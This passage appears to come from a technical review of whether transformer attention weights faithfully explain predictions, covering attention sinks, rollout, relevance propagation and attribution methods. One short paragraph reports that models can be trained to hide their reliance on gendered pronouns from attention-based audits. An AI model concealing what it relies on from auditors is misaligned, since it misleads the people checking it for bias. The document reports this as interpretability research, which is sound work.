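In 2022, Bibal and colleagues surveyed the papers on this dispute. They found that researchers often ignored related work in other areas and tested one or two tasks of their own choosing, on models that differed in several ways at once. Many also judged attention by its agreement with gradients or similar methods, although those methods can mislead too. Bibal and colleagues regard how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

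Vashishth and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task. Altering the weights matters little when a model classifies a single text, but it does serious damage when the model works with two texts, as in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention also agrees better with other measures of importance in these two-text tasks. The reason may be that which words are useful in one text depends on the other, so the model can't gather everything it needs into every hidden state in advance. Jain and Wallace's results fit this pattern only loosely. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.43 to 0.44 for sentence pairs, which was higher than for film reviews but no higher than for discharge summaries.

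The design of the model also matters. Tutek and Šnajder added a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On IMDB, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3% to 87.1%, but shuffling the attention weights then caused a drop of 43.3 points instead of 13.4. On SST, the drop from shuffling rose from 5.0 to 18.0 points. With the penalty, the models' predictions depend much more on where the attention falls, and each hidden state retains more information about its own word. Both are necessary for the weights to explain anything about words. Tutek and Šnajder caution that their method is not foolproof, and they had no independent record of which words should decide each text.

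Bibal and colleagues also report that researchers can deliberately train a model to place little attention on words it still relies on, such as gendered pronouns. People who audit such a model by its attention weights may wrongly conclude that it is unbiased.

The original opponents now largely agree. Jain and Wiegreffe say that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model, and that both search procedures found adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already cautioned against "a one-size-fits-all stance" in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020). *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), however, maintains that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect and that a suitably filtered part of it has a causal role in predicting the output.

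These findings may not fully apply to current language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), who examine the question for models that generate text, note in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that the 2019 tests mostly used classifiers that read a whole text before deciding. The dependence on contextual hidden states should still hold, since transformers also mix information between positions. But a transformer has no single row of weights to shuffle or erase. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a language model with 40 layers of 40 heads produces about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a text of 100 tokens.

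## Why can a token get a high weight and contribute little?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, so a token with a large weight and a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the output. In real transformers, many of the largest weights fall on separators, punctuation or the first token in the text, and these tokens have very short value vectors.

### Weight times value

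Take the three tokens from the first example again, with the same scores and weights but new values:

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| B | 0.19 | (3, 1) | (0.57, 0.19) | 0.60 |
| C | 0.02 | (1, 1) | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.03 |

B contributes almost eight times as much as A by vector length, even though A gets 79% of the attention. Nearly all of the head's weighted sum, about (0.67, 0.21), comes from B, but a grid of attention weights would show A as dominant.

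Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the length of each token's weighted contribution instead of its weight:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j,$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix (the formula omits constant terms). They include the output matrix because $f(x_j)$, scaled by the weight, is what the head adds to the residual stream. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the length of $f(x)$ within one of BERT's heads typically varied by about 22% around its mean. In the most extreme head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Weights are therefore a tolerable guide to most contributions but a very bad guide to some.

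The length of a token's contribution is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may not use the direction in which a token pushes the vector. Length measures how much a token adds at one layer, which can differ from how much it affects the output.

### Separator tokens as a "no-op"

BERT's input contains a separator token after each passage of text. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to these separators. If heads spread their attention evenly, two separators in a 128-token input would get less than 2%.

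Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head still has to put its weight somewhere when its function doesn't apply to a token. For example, the head that links direct objects to their verbs attends mostly to the separator when the querying word isn't a noun. Separators give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they collect information about the whole passage for other tokens to pick up. If they did, they should attend broadly to the passage.

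Clark and colleagues also measured how much small changes in each attention weight affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators hardly affected the loss. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't explain how a token can get most of a head's weight and still contribute little to the head's output.

A token with a high weight contributes little if its transformed value vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight a separator received in BERT, the shorter this vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). The high weight and the short vector largely cancel, so separators contribute little. Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). The weights alone therefore don't show that common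 words like "the" contribute less.

The same measure improves word alignment in translation, where end-of-sentence tokens have large weights and short value vectors. In the best layer of a German-to-English model, it lowered the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% when Kobayashi and colleagues matched each row to the output word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% when they matched it to the input word. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà improved the alignments slightly more by ignoring the end-of-sentence token. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from discounting those tokens, and little from comparing ordinary words more accurately.

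### What was already there

A head's output is also only an addition to the vector already at that position, and BERT then rescales the sum, a step known as layer normalisation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated what share of the result comes from other tokens:

$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}.$$

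Here $c_i$ is everything the attention layer brings in from other positions, and $p_i$ is the vector that was already there, together with whatever the position takes from itself. The average share depends heavily on how much of the computation one includes:

| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and values | 85.2% | 84.4% |
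| Weights, assuming the existing vector counts for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, values and the existing vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In each layer, only about a fifth of the information at a position comes from other positions, though the weights alone would imply almost all of it. This may be why Kovaleva and colleagues could make the weights of single BERT heads equal without losing accuracy. The share was somewhat higher for the masked words that BERT has to predict, at 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, which makes sense because it can only predict them from context.

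These figures cover one layer at a time, and the existing vector contains context from earlier layers. If each of twelve layers kept 81% of what it received, only about 8% of the original vector would remain at the end. So the small share per layer doesn't conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that BERT's final vectors respond mostly to other tokens.

### Attention sinks

Language models that write from left to right mostly use the first token as the one to attend to, so they don't need a separator. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to run models on very long texts. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. When only the most recent ones were kept to save memory, the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens were dropped.

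They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

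Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax. Its weights must sum to one, so any weight not needed elsewhere goes to tokens where it has little effect on the output. The first tokens suit this role because every later token can attend to them.

The three-token example shows how removing a token that contributes almost nothing can do so much damage. A's large weight keeps the contributions of B and C small. Without A, their weights rise to 0.89 and 0.11, and the head's sum goes from (0.67, 0.21) to about (2.79, 1.00), which is about four times as long.

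### When sinks emerge

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight exceeds 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this test on ordinary text and 91% did on random strings of tokens. No heads met it when the text was a single repeated token, because every position then has the same internal vector as the first, so attention spreads out among them.

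They also trained small models to see when sinks appear. In their standard set-up, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Sinks did not emerge when there was too little training data. The sink's position also depends on training. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink mostly moved to the second token.

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vector is much shorter than other tokens', as the no-op hypothesis predicts. Surprisingly, its key is short too. The token still scores highly because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, whatever the querying token is. A high score is therefore little evidence of any relation between the two tokens.

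Gu and colleagues tested this account by giving each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the model predicted text about as well as before. When they fixed the value to a long vector instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that the sink lets models place weight without adding anything to the output.

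Sinks also depend on the weights having to sum to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing the softmax with a function that scores each token independently reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and made predictions slightly worse. In a smaller model, sinks reappeared when Gu and colleagues used the same function but again forced the weights to sum to 1.

### Why would a model want to add nothing?

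*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves the vector at its own position almost unchanged.

One attention head in Google's Gemma 7B works like an if-else rule. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head contributes little when it attends to the start token.

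Barbero and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through Gemma's internal vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start token. This fits their theory, but removing the start token also makes the input unlike the model's training data, which could itself disturb the vectors.

Their training experiments avoid that problem. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts developed many, as expected if longer texts mean more mixing. The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters give the first token at least 80% of their attention, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. However, using their lower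 threshold, Gu and colleagues found that sinks became more common with size in only one of the model families they compared.

The two explanations are compatible. The softmax explains why a head needs a sink to do nothing, and avoiding over-mixing is one reason why doing nothing would so often be useful.

### Designs without sinks, and where models stand

If sinks are a workaround, a model with another way to do nothing shouldn't need them. One proposal, which Xiao and colleagues tested, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can sum to less than 1. It helped only a little in their small model, which still needed several initial tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had more success with a gate on each head's output:

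$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each entry of $W_g x_i$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A gate near 0 shuts off the head's output for that token, whichever tokens the head attends to. In one comparison, adding the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate also made the models better. In one with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and a version with a single gate per head, which takes less computation, did almost as well.

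A grid of attention weights from a gated model would look much cleaner, but the weights could still be misleading. A head may put a large weight on a relevant word while the head's gate is nearly closed, so measuring the word's contribution would require multiplying the weight by the gate as well as the value.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes sinks as a consistent feature of both language models and models that also process images. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that they start at about the second layer in Llama-2-7B, where the first token's weight and the length of its internal vector jump together.

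Other designs have sinks in other places. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on language tags and punctuation, wherever these occur in the text. In diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds, sinks move or vanish between rounds, and masking the largest ones does only minor harm (*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

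### Can one leave the sink out of a heatmap?

A sink appears as one bright column in an otherwise dim heatmap. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token for 76% of query-head pairs. Someone who reads the heatmap literally would conclude that most words in a text relate mainly to its first word.

Many researchers therefore drop the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. This is reasonable for the relation claim because rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the remaining weights. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends this filtering for any analysis that takes attention weights as input.

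Removing the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the remaining weights can hide how much the other tokens contribute. Suppose one token's attention weights are 0.95 on the sink and 0.04 and 0.01 on two other words, while a second token's weights are 0 on the sink and 0.8 and 0.2 on the same two words. After rescaling, the two rows look identical, although with the same values the head takes twenty times as much from the words in the second case. If the sink's value vector is short, a high weight on the sink suggests that the head adds little to the output, so a heatmap without the sink should at least be labeled with the amount of weight removed. Multiplying the weights by the values avoids this problem because it shrinks the sink's column without enlarging the others.

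*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink token can be essential to the model as a whole even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on texts that all began with the start token. Leaving that token out after training eliminated the sinks but raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed start token formed sinks on whatever token came first.

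The first word of a text may be relevant to what follows, so it is important to check that a token is a sink before discarding it. One sign of a sink is a short value vector. Another is that the position keeps its high weight when a different token is put there, as happened when Xiao and colleagues substituted line breaks.

### Different weights, same output

In long texts, different sets of weights can give a head the same output. Suppose each value is a single number, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) emphasise the middle token and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) emphasise the outer two, but both produce an output of 2, so the rest of the model receives the same number.

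Brunner and colleagues showed that this happens in general. Take one query and $n$ tokens whose values have $d_v$ entries. To change the weights by amounts $\delta_j$ without changing the output, two conditions must hold:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0.$$

Consider changes to the $n$ attention weights that meet two conditions. Keeping the output the same gives $d_v$ linear equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 gives one more. The $n$ changes are the unknowns, so when $n > d_v + 1$, the system has solutions other than zero.

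The new weights must also not be negative. The softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so making the changes small enough keeps every new weight from falling below zero. Any smaller multiple of those changes also works, so there are infinitely many alternatives. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to any text of more than 65 tokens. These alternatives leave the output exactly the same, unlike the adversarial weights that researchers searched for in text classifiers.

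Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that the values cancel out, calling the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak on separators in the middle layers. That fits with the separators' short values, since a weight on a value of zero has no effect on the sum. But effective attention can be negative, and its entries needn't sum to 1. *On explaining with attention matrices* offers a version whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. In texts of up to 64 tokens, effective attention is generally identical to ordinary attention, so it doesn't discount a separator whose value is short but not zero. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure discounts such separators in texts of any length.

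### Could a head produce the other weights?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof covers how the head uses its weights but not how it computes them from queries and keys, which can't produce every possible set of weights.

The length of the keys, $d_k$, limits which tables of weights are possible. The table of scores for a whole text is a product of queries and keys, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed $d_k$. Taking the logarithms of a proposed table of weights recovers the scores up to a constant for each query. If no choice of constants brings the rank to $d_k$ or less, no queries and keys of that length could have produced the weights.

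Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a classifier with 64-entry keys. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative tables. All of the tables had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced them.

This shows that arbitrary alternatives are usually impossible, but some alternatives may still exist. The researchers built theirs from random numbers, which almost always give a table of high rank, and a deliberate search might find one with a low enough rank. Counting unknowns also gives a mixed result. If the keys stay fixed, a 64-entry query has 64 adjustable numbers, and keeping a 64-entry output the same imposes 64 conditions, which normally leaves no continuous range of alternatives. If the keys can change too, there is more freedom. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are closer to unique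 than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still not reliably unique.

A trained model computes only one set of weights for a given text, so the existence of other weights that would have produced the same output doesn't cast doubt on what the head computed. But it does undermine the inference that the output depended on those particular weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest shortening the keys, which restricts the weights a head can produce, and lengthening the values, which imposes more conditions on any alternative weights that would give the same output. Neither change hurt accuracy in their tests. On film reviews, a standard classifier was right 88.8% of the time with two-entry keys and 80.3% with 64-entry keys. Lengthening the values to 512 entries raised accuracy with 64-entry keys to 87.7%. But these were single-layer classifiers trained from scratch on fairly simple tasks,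 and Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that harder tasks may need longer keys.

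## Can attention be combined across layers into a map of influence?

People who ask which words caused an output usually want one number per input token, which no single layer's attention weights can provide. The last layer's weights apply to vectors that already mix information from many tokens, and the first layer's weights leave out everything that later layers do. Since 2020, researchers have therefore tried to combine the weights from all layers into one map from the input to the output.

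### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this using only the attention weights. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. It has three steps:

1. In each layer $l$, average the attention patterns of all heads into one table, $W_l$.
2. Average this table with the identity matrix, $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$. The identity matrix stands for the vector that each position carries forward in the residual stream.
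3. Multiply the tables of all layers, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$.

Each row of the matrix product gives each input token's share of one position's final vector. That share is the sum of the weights of all paths from the token to the position, and a path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

Take a left-to-right model with two tokens and two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. The second token's weights are (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and (0.2, 0.8) in the second. Averaging them with the identity gives (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), so the first token's share in the second position's final vector is

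$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37.$$

A grid of the last layer's weights would show 0.20. Most of the 0.37 comes from information that reached the second position in the first layer and stayed there, which the last layer's weights don't measure.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that attention and the existing vector contribute equally. Without the identity matrix, the first token's share would be 0.68. The share would be 0.16 if attention supplied a fifth of each vector, which is closer than half to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT.

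The other method, attention flow, treats the same tables as a network of pipes and each weight as a pipe's capacity. It computes the largest amount that could flow between a position and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example the first token gets 0.1 through one path and 0.3 through the other, or 0.4 in total. The second token gets 0.7. The two add up to more than 1 because the method computes each token's flow separately. The method is also slow, since doubling the length of a text multiplies the amount of computation by about 16.

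Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model needs "key" and should ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking with each attention map. These are the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

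| Map | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That layer's weights alone | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods do much better than the last layer's weights, but the first layer's weights alone do about as well as either. The gains nearly disappeared when DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout may have done well on verbs partly because a single noun usually decides the answer.

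Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods favour early tokens in models with causal masking, which their own model did not have. The two-token example has this bias because the first token's position takes in nothing else, so the first token never loses any share it gains. Ten more layers like the second would raise its share from 0.37 to 0.78. Attention sinks make this worse, since rollout counts a large weight on a very short value vector as a large contribution.

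### Maps for a particular output

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout also produces the same map for every output. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical. To separate them, one can use the gradient of the output score with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the score for "cat" would change if that weight rose slightly.

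The simplest version is in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. Calling the resulting table $\bar{A}_l$, the method starts with $R = I$ and updates it layer by layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R.$$

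This is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I + \bar{A}_l$, so the method resembles rollout with different values in the matrices. A head may attend strongly to the cat's ear, but that weight contributes nothing to the map for "dog" if more attention there would not raise the score for "dog".

The 2020 version replaces the attention weight in this product with a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's value of 5 is the sum of 4 and 1, those two inputs receive 80% and 20% of its relevance. The total relevance should stay the same in every layer.

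Transformers cause two problems for this rule. When a head multiplies weights by values, the rule assigns the relevance of the whole product to each factor, which doubles the total relevance. The rule can also produce very large relevances when the terms of a sum nearly cancel. If the existing vector contributes 101 to an entry and the attention layer contributes −100, the entry is 1, but the rule assigns the two terms 101 and −100 times the entry's relevance. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores to keep the total constant and prevent such large values.

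They tested the maps by deletion on a vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of a photo. They masked each photo's pixels from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve for each order.

| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
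| Relevance × gradient, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Chefer and colleagues call their lead large, which is true compared with the last layer's attention but less so compared with rollout. With relevance and gradients, the last layer alone does about as well as rollout over all layers, so combining layers adds only one or two points. They also compared maps with outlines of objects in photos and with phrases people had marked in film reviews, but those comparisons measure plausibility, since a model may rely on something people wouldn't mark, such as the water around a boat.

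*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the relevance rules to handle attention layers throughout a language model. Some earlier versions left out the feed-forward layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *AttnLRP* assigns relevance to internal vectors as well as input tokens, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass, which produces gradients.

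Hand-written rules may still miss the components that matter. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn a score for every internal component, such as a head or a feed-forward layer. At each training step, they choose a random number $k$ and leave roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components alone. They replace the activity of the others with activity from a different prompt, then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. On a benchmark with 12 combinations of models and tasks, their method beat AttnLRP and every other method they tested. But the scores describe a whole task, so they can't show which words mattered in a particular prompt, which AttnLRP can do.

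### Tracing contributions backwards

Another approach starts at the output and follows the sums in the residual stream back towards the input. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat the attention weights as fixed at the values they had on that text, so every head's output splits exactly into one term per token. They then measure how close each term $z_j$ is to the total $y$:

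$$p_j = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each $p_j$ by their sum gives the term's importance. For example, the terms (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 2). Their closeness values are 4, 2 and 0, so their importances are 67%, 33% and 0%. Unlike the length of a contribution, this measure takes direction into account.

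The method starts from the model's final vector and keeps only the terms whose importance exceeds a threshold. It then moves to the positions and layers those terms came from and repeats the process down to the input. The result is a small network of routes for one prediction.

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on a standard task for GPT-2 Small, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already identified the heads responsible by replacing their activity with activity from similar sentences. The routes the method found consisted largely of the same heads. Computing them for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by replacement.

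The routes also included heads that attend to the previous token. The model uses these heads for both these sentences and the comparison sentences. Replacement finds only what differs between the two, so its results can change with the choice of comparison sentences. Ferrando and Voita showed this on another task, in which the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work had used comparison sentences with a starting year ending in 01, but the model still has to pick a later year there, and the routes hardly changed. When the starting year ended in 00, the heads known to compare the years became less important.

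The routes measure closeness to the vector at one position, not the effect on the answer, so a head that suppresses "John" gets a positive score, just like a head that promotes "Mary". Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) raise this objection in *Every Component is a Lookup* and propose UNPACK, a method with signed scores. It starts with how much each component's output raises or lowers the score of the answer. For a head, the best version divides this credit among the positions according to their attention weights and how far their values point in the direction of the head's output. It then divides each position's share among the earlier components that wrote to that position, and continues until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

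UNPACK uses the weights the model computed and needs neither gradients nor interventions. Its best versions also pass some credit to the components that shaped the head's queries and keys, and so caused it to attend where it did. On 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the best version gave the right name the most credit 97% of the time, compared with at most 21% when the method traced credit through the keys alone.

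Part of the 97% could be trivial, since credit for the answer "Mary" naturally goes to where "Mary" appears. So Chen and colleagues also traced the score of the wrong answer, "John", which appears twice. The first "John" received credit of 22.2 and the second only 7.3. In sentences with three different names, the name in the second John's place received 23.9 when they traced its own score and 8.7 when they traced the score of an unrelated name. The second "John" therefore gets about as little credit as an unrelated name would. This fits the known mechanism, in which the model detects the repeated name at its second mention and suppresses it.

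All of these experiments use one kind of sentence, for which the model's mechanism was already known. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the method describes what the model computed, not what it would do if something changed.

### Did the token help or hurt?

Deletion tests usually check whether a map ranks tokens by how much they affect the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked whether it also gets the direction of the effect right. They removed the token with the largest explanation weight, positive or negative. If the weight was positive, the model's confidence in its prediction should fall. If the confidence rises instead, the token was lowering it, and the explanation fails for that text.

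The model predicted a negative rating for a restaurant review that praised the "good service" but also mentioned "horrible garbage". Its attention weights are never negative, so both phrases appeared to be reasons for that rating.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. They removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results, because any single way might confuse the model for unrelated reasons. On restaurant reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0), explanations based on attention failed at these rates:

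| Explanation weight | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In roughly a third of cases, the token with the most attention made the model less confident in its answer. Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign of the gradient, but its size helps at least as much. Adding only the sign keeps the same top token but corrects, in many texts, whether it counts for or against the prediction, while adding only the size selects a different token that more often supports the prediction.

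The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so some failures may be noise around zero. Still, it catches errors that other tests miss. Explanations that got the direction wrong scored about as well on standard deletion tests as those that got it right. Those tests remove many tokens at once, which can hide a mistake about the top token.

No method passed in every setting. Attention multiplied by its gradient failed 14 percentage points more often in transformers than in simpler models, and almost all methods did worse as Liu and colleagues added layers.

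### Agreement between models and between maps

Many people can't inspect the model they want to explain, because its owner provides only its outputs. They might study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

They gave the models passages with yes-or-no questions, removed one sentence at a time, and measured how much the odds of the answer changed. For five open models, they also computed how much attention each sentence received. They compared pairs of models using $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's scores explains.

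| Scores compared between open models | Lowest $r^2$ | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Attention rollout | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The models attend to much the same sentences but depend on different ones. Noise can't explain most of this difference, since repeated measurements of the removal effects agreed at 0.91 or better. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on removal effects across all the models fell from 0.45 to 0.17, while agreement in average attention among the open models stayed high, at 0.80.

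Attention also barely predicted the effect of removal. Average attention in one model explained at most about 4% of the variation in removal effects, and rollout at most about 6%. This is partly the problem of direction again, because removal can push the answer either way. The strong agreement between models may partly reflect general patterns, such as attending to the start of a prompt or giving longer sentences more attention in total. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that similar attention is weak evidence that two models work in the same way.

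The maps also differ within a model, even though they summarise the same weights. Rollout was almost uncorrelated with average attention and with the largest weight a sentence received from any head ($r^2$ of at most 0.054). A claim about "where the model attends" therefore means little unless it specifies how the researchers combined the layers and heads.

### Is attention the right place to start?

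Bastings and Filippova argued that this effort is not worthwhile if the goal is to tell a model's developer which input tokens mattered for a prediction. Other methods measure this directly. Gradient-times-input multiplies the output's sensitivity to each token's vector by the vector itself. Integrated gradients averages the sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient can be close to zero once a model is confident. LRP and deletion also do this. Unlike an attention weight, these methods usually cover the whole computation from input to output. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers check attention against gradients and then recommend attention, when they could have used the gradients.

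The results since then mostly support this argument. Among attention maps, those that add gradients do best on deletion and direction tests. But input attribution can fail too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, integrated gradients got the direction wrong in 4% of cases with one model and 23% with another. Bastings and Filippova themselves warn that some input attribution methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores can hardly explain fully why a deep network made a prediction. They also think attention is worth studying for other purposes, such as learning what individual heads do.

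The best reply is that the model has to compute its attention anyway, while gradients and deletion require extra work. Bastings and Filippova reasoned that a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass, which is little computation for a classifier. But for a language model that answers questions about long documents, gradients need a lot of extra memory, and deletion requires running the model again for every removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore asked in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* whether attention could predict the effect of deletion if one knew which heads to trust.

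Heads differ greatly in this respect. When a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, answered a question about a football player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, called AT2, gives each head its own coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and scores a sentence $s$ by

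$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s),$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, they delete random sets of sentences from training texts, record how the probability of the original answer changes, and fit the scores to predict those changes. Explaining a new answer then requires no deletions. Rao and colleagues used a similar idea for proteins when they learned one number per head to predict contacts.

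Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how far the answer's probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and whether adding up the scores correctly ranked random sets of deletions by their effect. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. It worked for documents and for the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Using the scores to remove unimportant parts of a document also improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

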